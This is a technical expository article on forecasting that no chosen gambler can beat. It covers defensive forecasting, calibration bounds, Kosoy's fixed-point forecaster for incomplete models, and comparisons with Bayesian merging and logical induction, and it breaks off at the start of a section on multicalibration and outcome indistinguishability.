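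Every continuous betting function $S_n$ has a safe price, at which the gambler's capital cannot rise. If $S_n(p) = 0$ at some price $p$, the forecaster picks that price and there is no bet. If $S_n$ is never zero, it has the same sign at every price, by the intermediate value theorem. If it is always positive, the forecaster says 1, and the gambler pays 1 for tickets that pay at most 1. If it is always negative, the forecaster says 0, and the gambler sells tickets for nothing.

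The argument assumes nothing about how outcomes arise, and it holds even if the outcome is chosen in response to the forecast. It is also easy to program. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) calls the search for a safe price "anticorrelation search". The search checks the two endpoints and, if neither is safe, finds a zero by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten halvings narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width.

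A forecaster can defend against several gamblers at once. The forecaster gives each gambler $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to one, and adds up the betting functions with those weights. The sum is continuous, so in each round there is a price at which the combined capital $\sum_i w_i K_i$ does not rise. The combined capital starts at 1 and no gambler's capital is negative, so gambler $i$ can never hold more than $1/w_i$. For example, if one gambler buys $0.8-p$ tickets, another buys $0.3-p$ and they have equal weights, the safe price is 0.55. At that price the first gambler buys 0.25 tickets and the second sells 0.25, so their gains and losses cancel.

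### What continuity does

The method fails without continuity. Suppose a gambler buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any price of 0.5 or more. The number of tickets bought jumps from 1 to −1 without being zero at any price. Reality can answer every forecast below 0.5 with a 1 and every other forecast with a 0, so the gambler earns at least 0.5 per round. The statistician A. Philip Dawid used this sequence in 1985 to show that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence.

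If the gambler's stake instead falls steadily from 1 at a price of 0.49 to −1 at a price of 0.51, the forecaster can say 0.5, where the stake is zero and the gambler can't gain. Requiring the stake to vary continuously with the price therefore stops the gambler from exploiting arbitrarily small differences between prices. Vovk and colleagues argue that this requirement restricts the gambler little, because nobody who reads forecasts with finite precision could detect the failure in Dawid's example. Shafer and Vovk had already found continuous betting strategies for several key laws of probability, including the strong law of large numbers.

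Randomization can replace continuity. Let the forecaster toss a fair coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.5, and suppose reality knows this plan but must fix the outcome before the coin lands. The jumping gambler buys at 0.499 and sells at 0.5, so its expected profit is

$$\tfrac12 (y - 0.499) - \tfrac12 (y - 0.5) = 0.0005,$$

whatever $y$ is. By moving the two prices closer together every round, the forecaster can keep the gambler's total expected profit as small as it likes. This works only if reality cannot predict the coin. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) makes that condition explicit by adding a random number generator as a fourth player and letting the forecaster bet against it. Either the gambler's capital stays bounded, or the forecaster gets infinitely rich and so discredits the generator.

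### From a betting strategy to a guarantee

To get a particular guarantee, the designer picks a gambler that would get rich if the guarantee failed. Perdomo and Recht begin with a very simple goal, that the average forecast should match the average outcome. Let $E_n$ be the sum of the errors $y_i - p_i$ so far, and let the gambler buy $E_{n-1}$ tickets in round $n$. Then

$$E_n^2 = E_{n-1}^2 + 2E_{n-1}(y_n - p_n) + (y_n - p_n)^2 .$$

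The middle term is twice the gambler's profit, which a defensive forecaster keeps at or below zero. The last term is at most 1. So $E_n^2$ is at most $n$, and the average error is at most $1/\sqrt n$.

The forecasts themselves are useless for planning. The forecaster forecasts 1 when the sum of past errors is positive and can forecast 0 otherwise, which amounts to repeating the previous outcome. After every wet day, for example, it gives rain a probability of 1. Its average error is still at most $1/n$, much better than the general bound.

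Calibration is a more demanding goal. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when it says 70%, and likewise for every other number. To enforce this near a level $q$, Vovk and colleagues use a gambler that bets only when the forecast is close to $q$. Let $I(p)$ be a continuous bump that equals 1 at $q$ and falls to 0 a short distance away. With capital $K$ and a small number $\epsilon$, the gambler buys $\epsilon I(p) K$ tickets, so that after $n$ rounds it has

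$$K_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \epsilon\, I(p_i)(y_i - p_i)\bigr).$$

Suppose the forecaster keeps this below $C$. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1+t) \ge t - t^2$, which holds for $|t| \le 0.5$, gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(p_i)(y_i - p_i) \;\le\; \frac{\ln C}{\epsilon N} + \epsilon, \qquad N = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(p_i).$$

Here $N$ is roughly the number of forecasts near $q$, and the left side is the average amount by which the outcomes exceeded those forecasts. A second gambler with $-\epsilon$ bounds the error in the other direction. With 25 levels there are fifty gamblers, and if they have equal weights, none can hold more than 50. For $\epsilon = 0.02$ and ten thousand forecasts near a level, the average error there is at most 0.04 for any sequence of outcomes.

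Letting $\epsilon$ shrink and using many narrow bumps leads to a simpler betting function,

$$S_n(p) = \sum_{i<n} k(p, p_i)(y_i - p_i),$$

where $k(p, p_i)$ is large when the two forecasts are close. If past forecasts near some price were too low, the gambler buys there and the forecaster has to look elsewhere. Vovk and colleagues ran this rule on a thousand random bits, then a thousand 0s, then a thousand 1s. On the random bits its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running frequency of 1s. When the 0s began they dropped fairly quickly, and when the 1s began they rose but lingered around 0.5 on the way.

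With a suitable $k$, the rule also limits the *smooth calibration error*, which is the largest value of $\sum_t f(p_t)(y_t - p_t)$ over all functions $f$ with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. After $T$ rounds this error is at most of order $\sqrt T$. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that no forecaster can improve on that rate. Against fair coin tosses, a forecaster can do far better by adjusting its forecasts to cancel past errors, so their proof uses an adversary that counters this. The adversary raises the probability of a 1 when outcomes have so far exceeded the forecasts and lowers it when they have fallen short. If the accumulated error reaches $\sqrt T/3$, the adversary repeats one outcome until the end so that the error cannot shrink.

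Exact calibration, which treats 0.700 and 0.701 as unrelated forecasts, requires randomization. Perdomo and Recht achieve it by randomly rounding smooth forecasts to a grid. With a spacing of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, so the average is still 0.89. The total error then grows like $T^{2/3}$. According to Ji and Gu, the best known method improves on this only slightly, and the best lower bound is about $T^{0.544}$.

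Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration is exactly the property that makes it safe, in the long run, for someone with any bounded utility function to choose the best reply to each forecast.

### Larger forecasts and real data

With more than two outcomes, a forecast is a point $p$ in a convex set $Z$ of several dimensions, and the betting function $S(p)$ is a vector. A safe forecast must satisfy $S(p)\cdot(z - p) \le 0$ for every $z$ in $Z$. Halving an interval no longer works, and finding such a point is computationally intractable in general. In *Defensive Generation*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem by randomizing over forecasts so that the condition holds on average. Finding a suitable probability distribution takes only polynomial time in the dimension, even if $S$ is discontinuous.

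One of their examples is a joint forecast of daily rainfall in all fifty US states. Each day, the method outputs a full probability distribution. The means and covariances of these distributions pass every test in a large class, with an average error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Yet each distribution gives positive probability to only 51 rainfall patterns. It would be unreasonable to believe that no other pattern could occur, but tests of means and covariances cannot detect this flaw.

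*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) applies the binary method to combining weak predictors. The forecaster defends against two gamblers. One looks for weak predictors that correlate with the forecaster's errors, and the other checks whether the errors correlate with the forecasts themselves. On every sequence, the forecaster's mean squared error approaches or beats that of the best weighted combination of the weak predictors with bounded weights. Although the forecaster is designed for the worst case, it had the lowest error on two of four real data streams and came very close to the best method on the other two. The rival methods, which each maintain a hundred learners instead of one, took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

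### Protection only against the chosen bets

A defensive forecaster has no protection against a bet that its designer left out. Perdomo and Recht give the extreme example of a forecaster that must announce an upper bound on the next outcome each day, and whose bounds must hold 90% of the time. It can announce the highest possible value on nine days out of ten and the lowest on the tenth, and it will be right 90% of the time without looking at any data. They conclude that these guarantees are only as good as the standard of comparison, and that no algorithm can ensure that the future will resemble the past.

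The copied bits show the same weakness in calibration. A forecaster that gives 0.9 for every bit is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of both the free bits and the copied bits are 1s. No gambler that looks only at the forecasts can profit in the long run, but the copying gambler still makes its 3.3 million every hundred pairs.

The remedy is to add the copying gambler to the mixture with some weight $w$. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the forecaster gives to the wrong value of copied bit $t$. As long as the rule holds, each copied bit multiplies the copying gambler's capital by $1 + e_t$, which is at least $2^{e_t}$. That capital can never exceed $1/w$, so

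$$\sum_t e_t \le \log_2 (1/w).$$

If the copying gambler has a weight of 0.01, the total error on all copied bits stays below 6.7 forever. Solomonoff induction can have infinite total error on such sequences, though it covers every computable rule, while this forecaster covers only the rules on its list. The bound holds whatever the other gamblers bet on, even if the free bits are random or chosen by an adversary. The copying gambler doesn't bet on the free bits, so it loses nothing when they are hard to predict, whereas the fair-copy model lost its weight on those bits.

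A betting strategy is therefore a natural way to represent a partial hypothesis. But this forecaster sets prices only for bets on the next bit, so a gambler cannot bet now that the copying rule will still hold a thousand pairs later. Kosoy extends the method to bets on the entire future sequence and to countably many gamblers.

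## Kosoy's forecaster: a market that no gambler can beat

A defensive forecaster for binary outcomes announces one price per round, whereas Kosoy's 2017 forecaster announces a probability measure over the entire future after every observation. A gambler can therefore bet today on what will happen a thousand pairs from now. The designer supplies a countable list of incomplete models, and the forecasts converge to every model on the list that is true.

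### The theorem

Let $x_{:n}$ be the first $n$ observations and $F_n(x_{:n})$ the measure that the forecaster announces after seeing them. For each model $M$ on the list $\mathcal H$, a regular upper bound supplies a convex set $M_n(x_{:n})$ of measures that remain possible at that point. The theorem asserts that some forecaster $F$ has the following property. For every $M \in \mathcal H$ and every environment $\mu^* \in M$, with $\mu^*$-probability 1,

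$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\bigl(F_n(x_{:n}),\, M_n(x_{:n})\bigr) = 0,$$

where $d_n$ measures how far the forecast is from the nearest member of the set. A single forecaster has to achieve this for all the models at once, without knowing which of them are true.

### Measuring distance between forecasts

The distance $d_n$ is a version of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which compares two measures by the expected values they give to payoffs. A payoff is a function $f$ of the future sequence. The metric admits only payoffs whose largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1, and sets

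$$d(\mu,\nu) = \sup_f \bigl(E_\mu[f] - E_\nu[f]\bigr).$$

Up to constant factors, this is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability.

A slope makes sense only if there is a distance between futures. For the copied bits, Kosoy puts two futures at distance $2^{-j}$ if they first differ $j$ steps ahead, where $j=0$ is the next observation. An admissible payoff can then depend strongly on the next few observations but only slightly on much later ones.

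The count of steps has to restart from the present in every round, so the metric has an index $n$. If the count always started from the first observation, then after $n$ rounds all futures consistent with the past would agree on their first $n$ entries and lie within $2^{-n}$ of one another. Any two forecasts would then converge to each other automatically, and a forecaster that predicted zeros forever would count as converging to every model.

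The choice of metric also determines how far ahead the forecasts become reliable. If the observations up to step $j$ decide whether an event happens, a payoff of 1 for that event has a slope of at most $2^j$. Two forecasts at distance $d$ can therefore disagree about its probability by at most $(2^j+1)\,d$. For $d = 0.0001$, that is 0.0003 for a match in the next pair and 0.05 for a match in the fifth pair. For the fifteenth pair, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless until $d$ is far smaller, but it eventually becomes useful for any fixed horizon as $d$ shrinks to zero. A designer who cares about longer horizons can pick a metric that discounts the future more slowly.

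### Bets on the whole future

A bet is a function $\beta(\mu, x)$ that depends continuously on the forecast $\mu$ and on the full sequence $x$. To make it fair at the forecaster's prices, the gambler pays the expected value that the forecast assigns to it, so the payoff is

$$V\beta(\mu,x) = \beta(\mu,x) - E_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[\beta(\mu,x')\bigr].$$

If $\beta$ is 1 when pair 1,000 matches and 0 otherwise, this is the familiar ticket, which costs the forecast probability of a match and pays 1 if the pair matches.

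Unlike a bet on the next bit, such a bet can stay open for a long time. So after $n$ rounds the gambler has a range of possible totals, from the worst case to the best case over all futures consistent with the observations so far. A forecaster *dominates* a gambler if, on every sequence where the gambler's worst case stays above some fixed level forever, its best case stays below some fixed level forever. This means that a gambler that never goes into infinite debt can't make an infinite profit.

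The Bayesian with two false models does not dominate a gambler that buys one ticket per pair, betting that the copied bit will match the free bit. At the Bayesian's long-run prices, the gambler gains 0.1 on nine pairs out of ten and 0.9 on the tenth, an average of 0.18 per pair, and it never risks more than the price of one ticket.

### A forecast that makes a bet unwinnable

The intermediate value theorem gives a safe price for a single binary outcome, but for measures on infinite sequences Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem. For each forecast $\mu$, let $K(\mu)$ be the set of measures supported on the sequences that maximize $\beta(\mu,\cdot)$. This set is always convex and nonempty, and $K$ has a closed graph, so by the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem some forecast $\mu$ belongs to $K(\mu)$.

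At that forecast the gambler cannot win. The forecast considers only the sequences that are best for the gambler, so the price of the bet is already its maximum:

$$V\beta(\mu,x) = \beta(\mu,x) - \max_{x'}\beta(\mu,x') \le 0 \quad\text{for every } x.$$

With one binary outcome, this gives back the rule for choosing a safe price in defensive forecasting.

In each round, the forecaster restricts the search to sequences that begin with the actual observations. The Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem ensures that the forecaster can make its choice of fixed point depend measurably on the history, which the probability arguments require.

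### From one gambler to countably many

A weighted sum of gamblers is itself a gambler, but keeping the sum from winning would not guarantee that the forecaster keeps each gambler from winning. The gamblers here, unlike those in the binary game, have no limit on their debts, so one gambler's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited winnings in the sum.

Kosoy therefore gives the gamblers budgets. For a budget $b$, a modified copy of the gambler makes the same bets as the original until a bet could bring its total loss to more than $b$. It shrinks that bet to fit and stops betting once its worst case reaches $-b$. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a gambler needs, so the construction includes a copy for every whole number $b$, with weight $1/b^3$. Altogether these copies can lose at most

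$$\sum_{b\ge1} b\cdot\frac{1}{b^3} = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64 .$$

Gambler number $k$, counting from zero, then gets the weight $1/(k+1)^2$, so all the gamblers together can lose at most $(\pi^2/6)^2 \approx 2.71$.

The forecaster ensures that this combined bet cannot make money in any round. Suppose a gambler's losses stay bounded. All its copies with large enough budgets bet as it does. If its winnings grew without limit, theirs would too, and the other copies and gamblers could not offset them because their combined losses never exceed 2.71. The combined winnings would then be positive, which is impossible. So the forecaster dominates every gambler on the list.

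### Gamblers for an incomplete model

Dominance protects only against the gamblers on the list, so each incomplete model needs gamblers that profit whenever the forecast strays from it. Suppose the forecast $\mu$ lies at distance $r$ from the set of measures that the model still allows. Convexity makes it possible to separate the two, much as a straight line separates a point in the plane from a disk that doesn't contain it. For a tolerance $\varepsilon < r$, the Hahn–Banach theorem yields a payoff $f$ with

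$$\|f\| \le r - \varepsilon, \qquad E_\nu[f] - E_\mu[f] \ge \tfrac12 (r-\varepsilon)\,r \quad\text{for every allowed } \nu .$$

Here $\|f\|$ is the sum of $f$'s largest absolute value and its steepest slope. The gambler buys $f$ at the forecaster's price. The gambler's expected profit is positive whichever member of the set is the true environment, so it doesn't have to guess what the adversary will do.

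The independent model's forecast for one pair gives a mismatch a probability of 0.18. If we ignore everything after that pair, the best admissible payoff is 0.2 for a match and $-0.2$ for a mismatch. Its expected value is 0.2 under every distribution that obeys the copying rule but 0.128 under the forecast, so the forecast is 0.072 away from the rule. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the gambler multiplies this payoff by 0.062 and expects a profit of about 0.0045. The profit needs to be only half that large to satisfy the inequality above, which lets the gambler vary its bet continuously with the forecast, as the fixed-point theorem requires. Continuity is also why the bet shrinks to zero as the distance falls to $\varepsilon$.

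This step fails without convexity. If the hypothesis is that a coin's probability of heads is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, a forecast of 1/2 is wrong in both cases. But buying heads loses money on average in the first case and selling heads loses money on average in the second, so no single bet against the forecast makes money on average in both.

### Waiting for old bets to settle

Dominance may not apply to a gambler even if every bet it makes wins. Suppose at each pair $n$ the gambler buys a ticket for 0.9 on a match in pair $2n$. The copying rule holds, so every ticket eventually earns 0.1. But after $n$ pairs, about half of the tickets are still open. The settled ones have earned about $0.05n$, while the open ones could still lose about $0.45n$. The gambler's worst case falls without limit as $n$ grows, so dominance places no restriction on the forecaster against this gambler.

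Kosoy's gamblers avoid this by waiting to place a new bet until the best and worst possible payoffs from all their existing bets differ by at most 1. Since payoffs depend continuously on the sequence, later observations affect an old bet less and less, so the gamblers can always bet again eventually.

They are also *prudent*, meaning that their expected profit is always at least a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the spread between the best and worst payoff of the bet. By the separation step, the expected profit is at least $\tfrac12\varepsilon\|f\|$ and the spread is at most $2\|f\|$, so $\alpha = \varepsilon/4$ works.

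### From bounded winnings to convergence

Let $X_n$ be the gambler's total and $Y_n$ the spread of its bet in round $n$. If the model is true, $X_n$ rises on average by at least $\alpha Y_n$ per round. Kosoy proves that with probability 1 the total does not fall without limit, and that if it stays bounded above, the sum of the spreads is finite.

To see why, group the rounds into blocks in which the spreads add up to about one unit. After $k$ blocks the total should have grown by at least $\alpha k$. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability that a sum of bounded fair bets strays far from its starting point. Here it implies that the total falls short of $\alpha k$ by more than $k^{3/4}$ with probability at most $e^{-\sqrt{k}/18}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many such shortfalls occur. Since $\alpha k$ eventually outgrows $k^{3/4}$,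 a gambler that keeps making substantial bets must become infinitely rich.

The forecaster, however, dominates the gambler, so the winnings are bounded and the spreads have a finite sum. From some round on, old bets no longer delay new ones, and the gambler places every bet its strategy prescribes. Its expected profit per round must then tend to zero. If $r_n$ is the distance from the forecast to the model in round $n$, that profit is at least $\tfrac12(r_n-\varepsilon)r_n$ whenever $r_n$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. So for every $\delta>0$, $r_n$ exceeds $\varepsilon+\delta$ in only finitely many rounds.

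The last step of the proof assigns each model one gambler for each tolerance $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$. There are countably many models and tolerances, so the list of gamblers is countable. One forecaster therefore dominates them all, and its distance to every true model goes to zero.

### The copied bits with two partial hypotheses

The Bayesian had to choose between a model that was right about the free bits and one that was right about the copied bits. Suppose the list instead contains two incomplete models. One requires each free bit to be 1 with probability 0.9, whatever came before, and leaves the copied bits open. The other is the copying rule. The environment satisfies both, so the forecasts converge to both, and the forecast for the next pair approaches 0.9 for 11 and 0.1 for 00. This is the biased-copy model's forecast, even though that model is not on the list.

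Adding the false hypothesis that the free bits are fair does no lasting harm. Its gamblers bet against the price of 0.9 and lose. They use up their budgets one after another, and the weight of those still betting tends to zero. If an adversary chooses the free bits instead, the hypothesis about their frequency may fail, but the forecaster still learns the copying rule.

### Comparison with merging of opinions

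The classical counterpart of this theorem is the Blackwell–Dubins theorem of 1962 on the merging of opinions. Let $P$ be a forecaster's prior over sequences and $Q$ the true measure. If every event with positive probability under $Q$ also has positive probability under $P$ (absolute continuity), then with $Q$-probability 1 the conditional probabilities of $P$ and $Q$ converge in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, including events that no finite number of observations can settle. A Bayesian who gives the true model positive weight always meets the absolute continuity condition. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is also essentially necessary.

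Kosoy's conclusion is weaker because the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric compares forecasts only on continuous payoffs. For example, suppose that after $n$ pairs a forecaster gives every future pair a mismatch probability of $1/n$, independently. The probability that any given future pair matches tends to 1, and the distance to the copying rule is at most of order $1/n$. But the forecaster is always certain the rule will break someday, so its total variation distance from the rule stays at 1. A bet that the rule holds forever could correct this, but it can never pay out after finitely many observations, and its payoff isn't continuous. As of 2017, it was an open question whether a version of the theorem holds for total variation.

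Other results on merging concern only forecasts one step ahead. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) study this "weak merging", which Kalai and Lehrer introduced, in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) also covers only the next step, because a forecaster in Shafer and Vovk's game makes no assumptions about anything outside the game. Kosoy's forecaster states a complete measure every time, so one can also study its longer-range forecasts.

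Kosoy's theorem also holds for every environment that obeys the copying rule, which merging cannot achieve because no single prior $P$ satisfies absolute continuity for all of them. The free bits might be tosses of a coin with any bias $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so $P$ would have to give positive probability to each event "the long-run frequency of 1s among the free bits is $\theta$". These events are disjoint and there are uncountably many of them, but a probability measure can give positive probability to only countably many disjoint events. Kosoy's forecaster avoids this problem because it only has to approach the set, not the true measure inside it.

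### Comparison with logical induction

Kosoy adapted the method from work on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. A reasoner may know how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π without having done it. Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about that digit, since its value follows from the axioms. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) let such a reasoner assign a price to each mathematical sentence, as if it were a share worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at bounded risk. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 survey for mathematicians, still presents this criterion as one answer to the problem.

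The existence proof in *Logical Induction* has the same structure as Kosoy's. It describes how to find prices at which a given trader makes no trades, then how to combine the traders into one "supertrader" that takes more of them into account each day. Traders must respond continuously to prices, for the same reason as in defensive forecasting. Kosoy writes "forecaster" and "gambler" where Garrabrant and colleagues write "market" and "trader".

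Kosoy lists four differences:

- The subject is sequences of observations, not formal logic.
- Each forecast is a probability measure on a space of sequences. A logical inductor assigns numbers to finitely many sentences at a time, and those numbers obey the laws of probability only in the limit.
- Expected values need no special treatment, because a measure already defines them.
- Observations can be random, whereas a deductive process releases a fixed series of theorems. This is why Kosoy's conclusion holds with probability 1 and needs the martingale argument.

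The two guarantees also differ in coverage. A logical inductor learns any pattern that a polynomial-time trader could exploit, while Kosoy's forecaster learns only the models on its list. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the shorter paper that Kosoy cites, states that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Kosoy's models need not be computable, but the forecaster need not be either, because the fixed-point and selection theorems show that suitable forecasts exist without giving a way to calculate them.

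Garrabrant and colleagues call even their computable algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They acknowledge that it uses resources inefficiently, has poor convergence bounds and does not make decisions.

### What the theorem leaves out

Incomplete models make the restriction to countable lists less limiting. A coin's bias can be any real number between 0 and 1, so a countable list of complete models must miss almost all possible biases. But the designer can list, for each interval with rational endpoints, an incomplete model that requires the probability of heads to lie in that interval after every history. A coin with bias $1/\sqrt2$ satisfies infinitely many of these models, including ones with arbitrarily narrow intervals. The forecasts converge to every model the coin satisfies, and therefore to $1/\sqrt2$.

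The absence of a convergence rate is more serious. Nothing in the theorem prevents the forecasts from being useless for the first trillion rounds. Some dependence on the model is unavoidable, since no learner can distinguish two models before their predictions differ, and Bayesian learning has the same limitation. The construction does yield a limit on total winnings, at least when bets are bounded and every gambler takes part from the start. Suppose gambler $k$ buys half a ticket on each copied bit once it has seen the free bit. While the rule holds it never risks losing as much as 1, so all its budgeted copies, with a total weight of about 1.2, bet in full. Since the grand total is never positive, the gambler's winnings are at most $2.71\,(k+1)^2/1.2$. It earns half of the forecaster's error on each copied bit, and therefore

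$$\sum_t e_t \le 4.5\,(k+1)^2 .$$

For the tenth gambler on the list, the errors on all copied bits add up to at most 450. In the binary game, the bound for a gambler with the same weight of 1/100 was lower, at 6.6, because that gambler reinvested its winnings. Neither bound determines when the errors occur.

The theorem also concerns a forecaster that only observes. An agent that trusted the forecasts could do badly, because forecasts that converge to a set can still be anywhere inside it. In the traffic example, the city's hypothesis allows the forecast "everyone drives to the beach", but a city that optimized its lights for that forecast would do very badly on a day when everyone went to the cinema.

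### Computing the forecasts

MIRI's announcement of the paper emphasized that incomplete models let an agent make predictions about environments at least as complex as itself. The theorem does allow such environments, but the paper sets aside the question of whether an agent could run the forecaster.

Kosoy's informal forum note, *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, compares the difficulty of this approach with that of Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference is efficient for a modest number of hypotheses whose next-step predictions can be computed efficiently. Dominating even a modest number of efficient gamblers seems harder, because it requires a fixed point. Finding a fixed point is often as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, which includes computing Nash equilibria and for which no efficient algorithm is known.

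The note proposes restricting the gamblers to those who always bet in the direction in which some convex function $g$ of the forecast falls, so that $\beta = -dg$. If the forecast minimizes $g$, the gambler cannot profit on any sequence. This is because the gambler's payoff on a sequence equals the rate at which $g$ would fall if the forecast moved toward that sequence, and at a minimum no such move lowers $g$. The note's inequality for this result has its sign reversed, but the conclusion is correct. Sums of convex functions are convex, so a forecaster can handle many of these gamblers by solving one convex optimization problem.

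The binary gambler that buys $0.8-p$ tickets is of this kind, with $g(p) = \tfrac12(p-0.8)^2$. Adding a gambler of equal weight that buys $0.3-p$ tickets moves the minimum of the weighted sum to 0.55, the same safe price as before. For an incomplete model, $g$ would be something like a convex function of the distance between the forecast and the model. The forecaster would then look for the forecast that minimizes the weighted sum of these penalties. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance is not differentiable everywhere, so the idea needs either a smoothed distance or a more general kind of gambler. Kosoy suggested the idea for later work but did not develop it in the note.

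Even with convexity, long-range forecasts would take a lot of computation. The note suggests making the problem finite by ignoring everything after some number of observations. But a general joint forecast of just the next 20 bits already has about a million probabilities, and each further bit doubles that number.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the fixed point in another way, by randomizing their forecasts, and their time per round grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They also bound how fast the error shrinks. For example, in a physical system with a hidden state and possibly adversarial noise, the average error on tests that are linear in the last $\ell$ observations shrinks like $\sqrt{\ell/T}$ over $T$ rounds. This assumes nothing about the noise except that the observations stay bounded. However, the guarantee covers averages over rounds, whereas Kosoy's forecasts must approach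 the model in every late round. Farina and Perdomo prove their guarantee by reducing the problem to multicalibration, which requires a forecaster's errors to average out under every test in a chosen class.

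## Multicalibration: predictions that pass a chosen class of tests

The constant forecast of 0.9 for the copied bits is calibrated, but it misses the copying rule. Grouping the copied bits by the free bit before them reveals the mistake, because they are always 1 after a free 1 and always 0 after a free 0. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a class that the designer chooses, such as "copied bits that follow a 0". Choosing the class doesn't require assuming anything about the environment, so a forecaster can meet the requirement on any data.

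### The definition

Suppose each case has known features $x$ and a binary outcome $y \in \{0,1\}$, and a predictor $f$ gives the probability $f(x)$ that $y=1$. The predictor is calibrated if, for every value $v$ it predicts, the average outcome among cases with $f(x)=v$ is $v$.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that calibration on a group rules out little. Suppose half the members of a group are certain to repay a loan and the other half are certain to default. A bank that gives every member a 1/2 probability of repaying is perfectly calibrated on the group, and it may turn down every reliable borrower. If the bank's data are enough to tell the two halves apart, requiring calibration on each half would force the bank to distinguish them.

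For a class $\mathcal C$ of groups, their condition is that for every group $S \in \mathcal C$ and every predicted value $v$,

$$\bigl|\,E[\,y \mid x\in S,\ f(x)=v\,] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha ,$$

except on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of each group. The groups may overlap, and a simple computation on the features should be enough to decide who belongs to them. With 100 yes-or-no features, for example, there are about 3.9 million groups of the form "has these four features". A weaker condition, *multiaccuracy*, compares only the average prediction in each group with the average outcome.

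### Patching

The algorithm for finding such a predictor is short:

1. Predict 1/2 for every case.
2. Look for a group $S$ and a value $v$ such that the outcomes of the members with prediction $v$ do not average close to $v$.
3. Change the prediction for those members to their average outcome, and return to step 2. If there is no such group and value, stop.

To see why it stops, let $\beta$ be the share of all cases that a patch affects, and let $\delta$ be the average of $y - v$ over them. The patch changes their prediction from $v$ to $v+\delta$, so the mean squared error over all cases falls by

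$$\beta\,E\bigl[(y-v)^2 - (y-v-\delta)^2\bigr] = \beta\,(2\delta\cdot\delta - \delta^2) = \beta\delta^2 .$$

Suppose the algorithm patches only when the violation, weighted by its share of the population, is at least $\alpha$, so that $\beta|\delta| \ge \alpha$. Since $\beta$ is at most 1, $\beta\delta^2 \ge (\beta\delta)^2 \ge \alpha^2$. Each patch therefore lowers the mean squared error by at least $\alpha^2$, and because that error is always between 0 and 1, there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ patches. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 100 patches, or 25 if the algorithm starts from a prediction of 1/2, where the error is exactly 1/4. This bound doesn't depend on the number of groups or on the complexity of the process that produces the outcomes.

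A constant prediction of 0.9 on the copied bits has a mean squared error of 0.09. The bits that follow a 0 make up a tenth of the cases and are all 0, so their weighted violation is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Patching the prediction for these bits lowers the error by 0.081. The bits that follow a 1 also have a weighted violation of 0.09, and patching their prediction removes the remaining 0.009, so the predictor now gets every copied bit exactly right.

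With $\alpha = 0.1$, however, the algorithm would have made neither patch, because both violations are below the threshold. A weighted threshold can tolerate predictions that are completely wrong about a small group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore measure the gap $|\delta|$ over the affected cases alone, which here would give 0.9. This stricter standard requires more patches. If every group contains at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population, and the algorithm sorts predictions into intervals of width $\lambda$ and skips intervals that contain less than a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of the group, each patch is guaranteed to lower the error by only about $\alpha^3\lambda\gamma$. With all three parameters at 0.1, the upper bound on the number of patches is on the order of 100,000.

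### The cost of finding a violation

Patching takes little computation. The search takes more because the basic algorithm goes through every group, so search time grows in proportion to the size of $\mathcal C$.

A faster search needs a *weak agnostic learner* for the class, which takes labeled examples. If membership in some group of the class correlates noticeably with the labels, the learner must return a function that also correlates with them, though perhaps less strongly. The patching procedure labels each case that has prediction $v$ with its error, $v-y$, and labels all other cases 0. A violated group then correlates with these labels or with their negatives, so the learner returns a correlated function. Moving the predictions along that function lowers the squared error, even if the function doesn't match any group.

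Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse. Any method for multicalibration can be turned into a weak agnostic learner by training a predictor on the labels and taking the sign of its predictions. So the two problems are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, agnostic learning takes time at least $|\mathcal C|^t$ for some classes, where $t>0$ is a constant. That may be manageable for millions of groups, but not for a class of exponential size.

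The finished predictor is much simpler than the search, since it only has to apply the patches in order. If a circuit of size $s$ can decide membership in each group, a circuit of size about $s/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ can compute the predictions.

### Outcome indistinguishability

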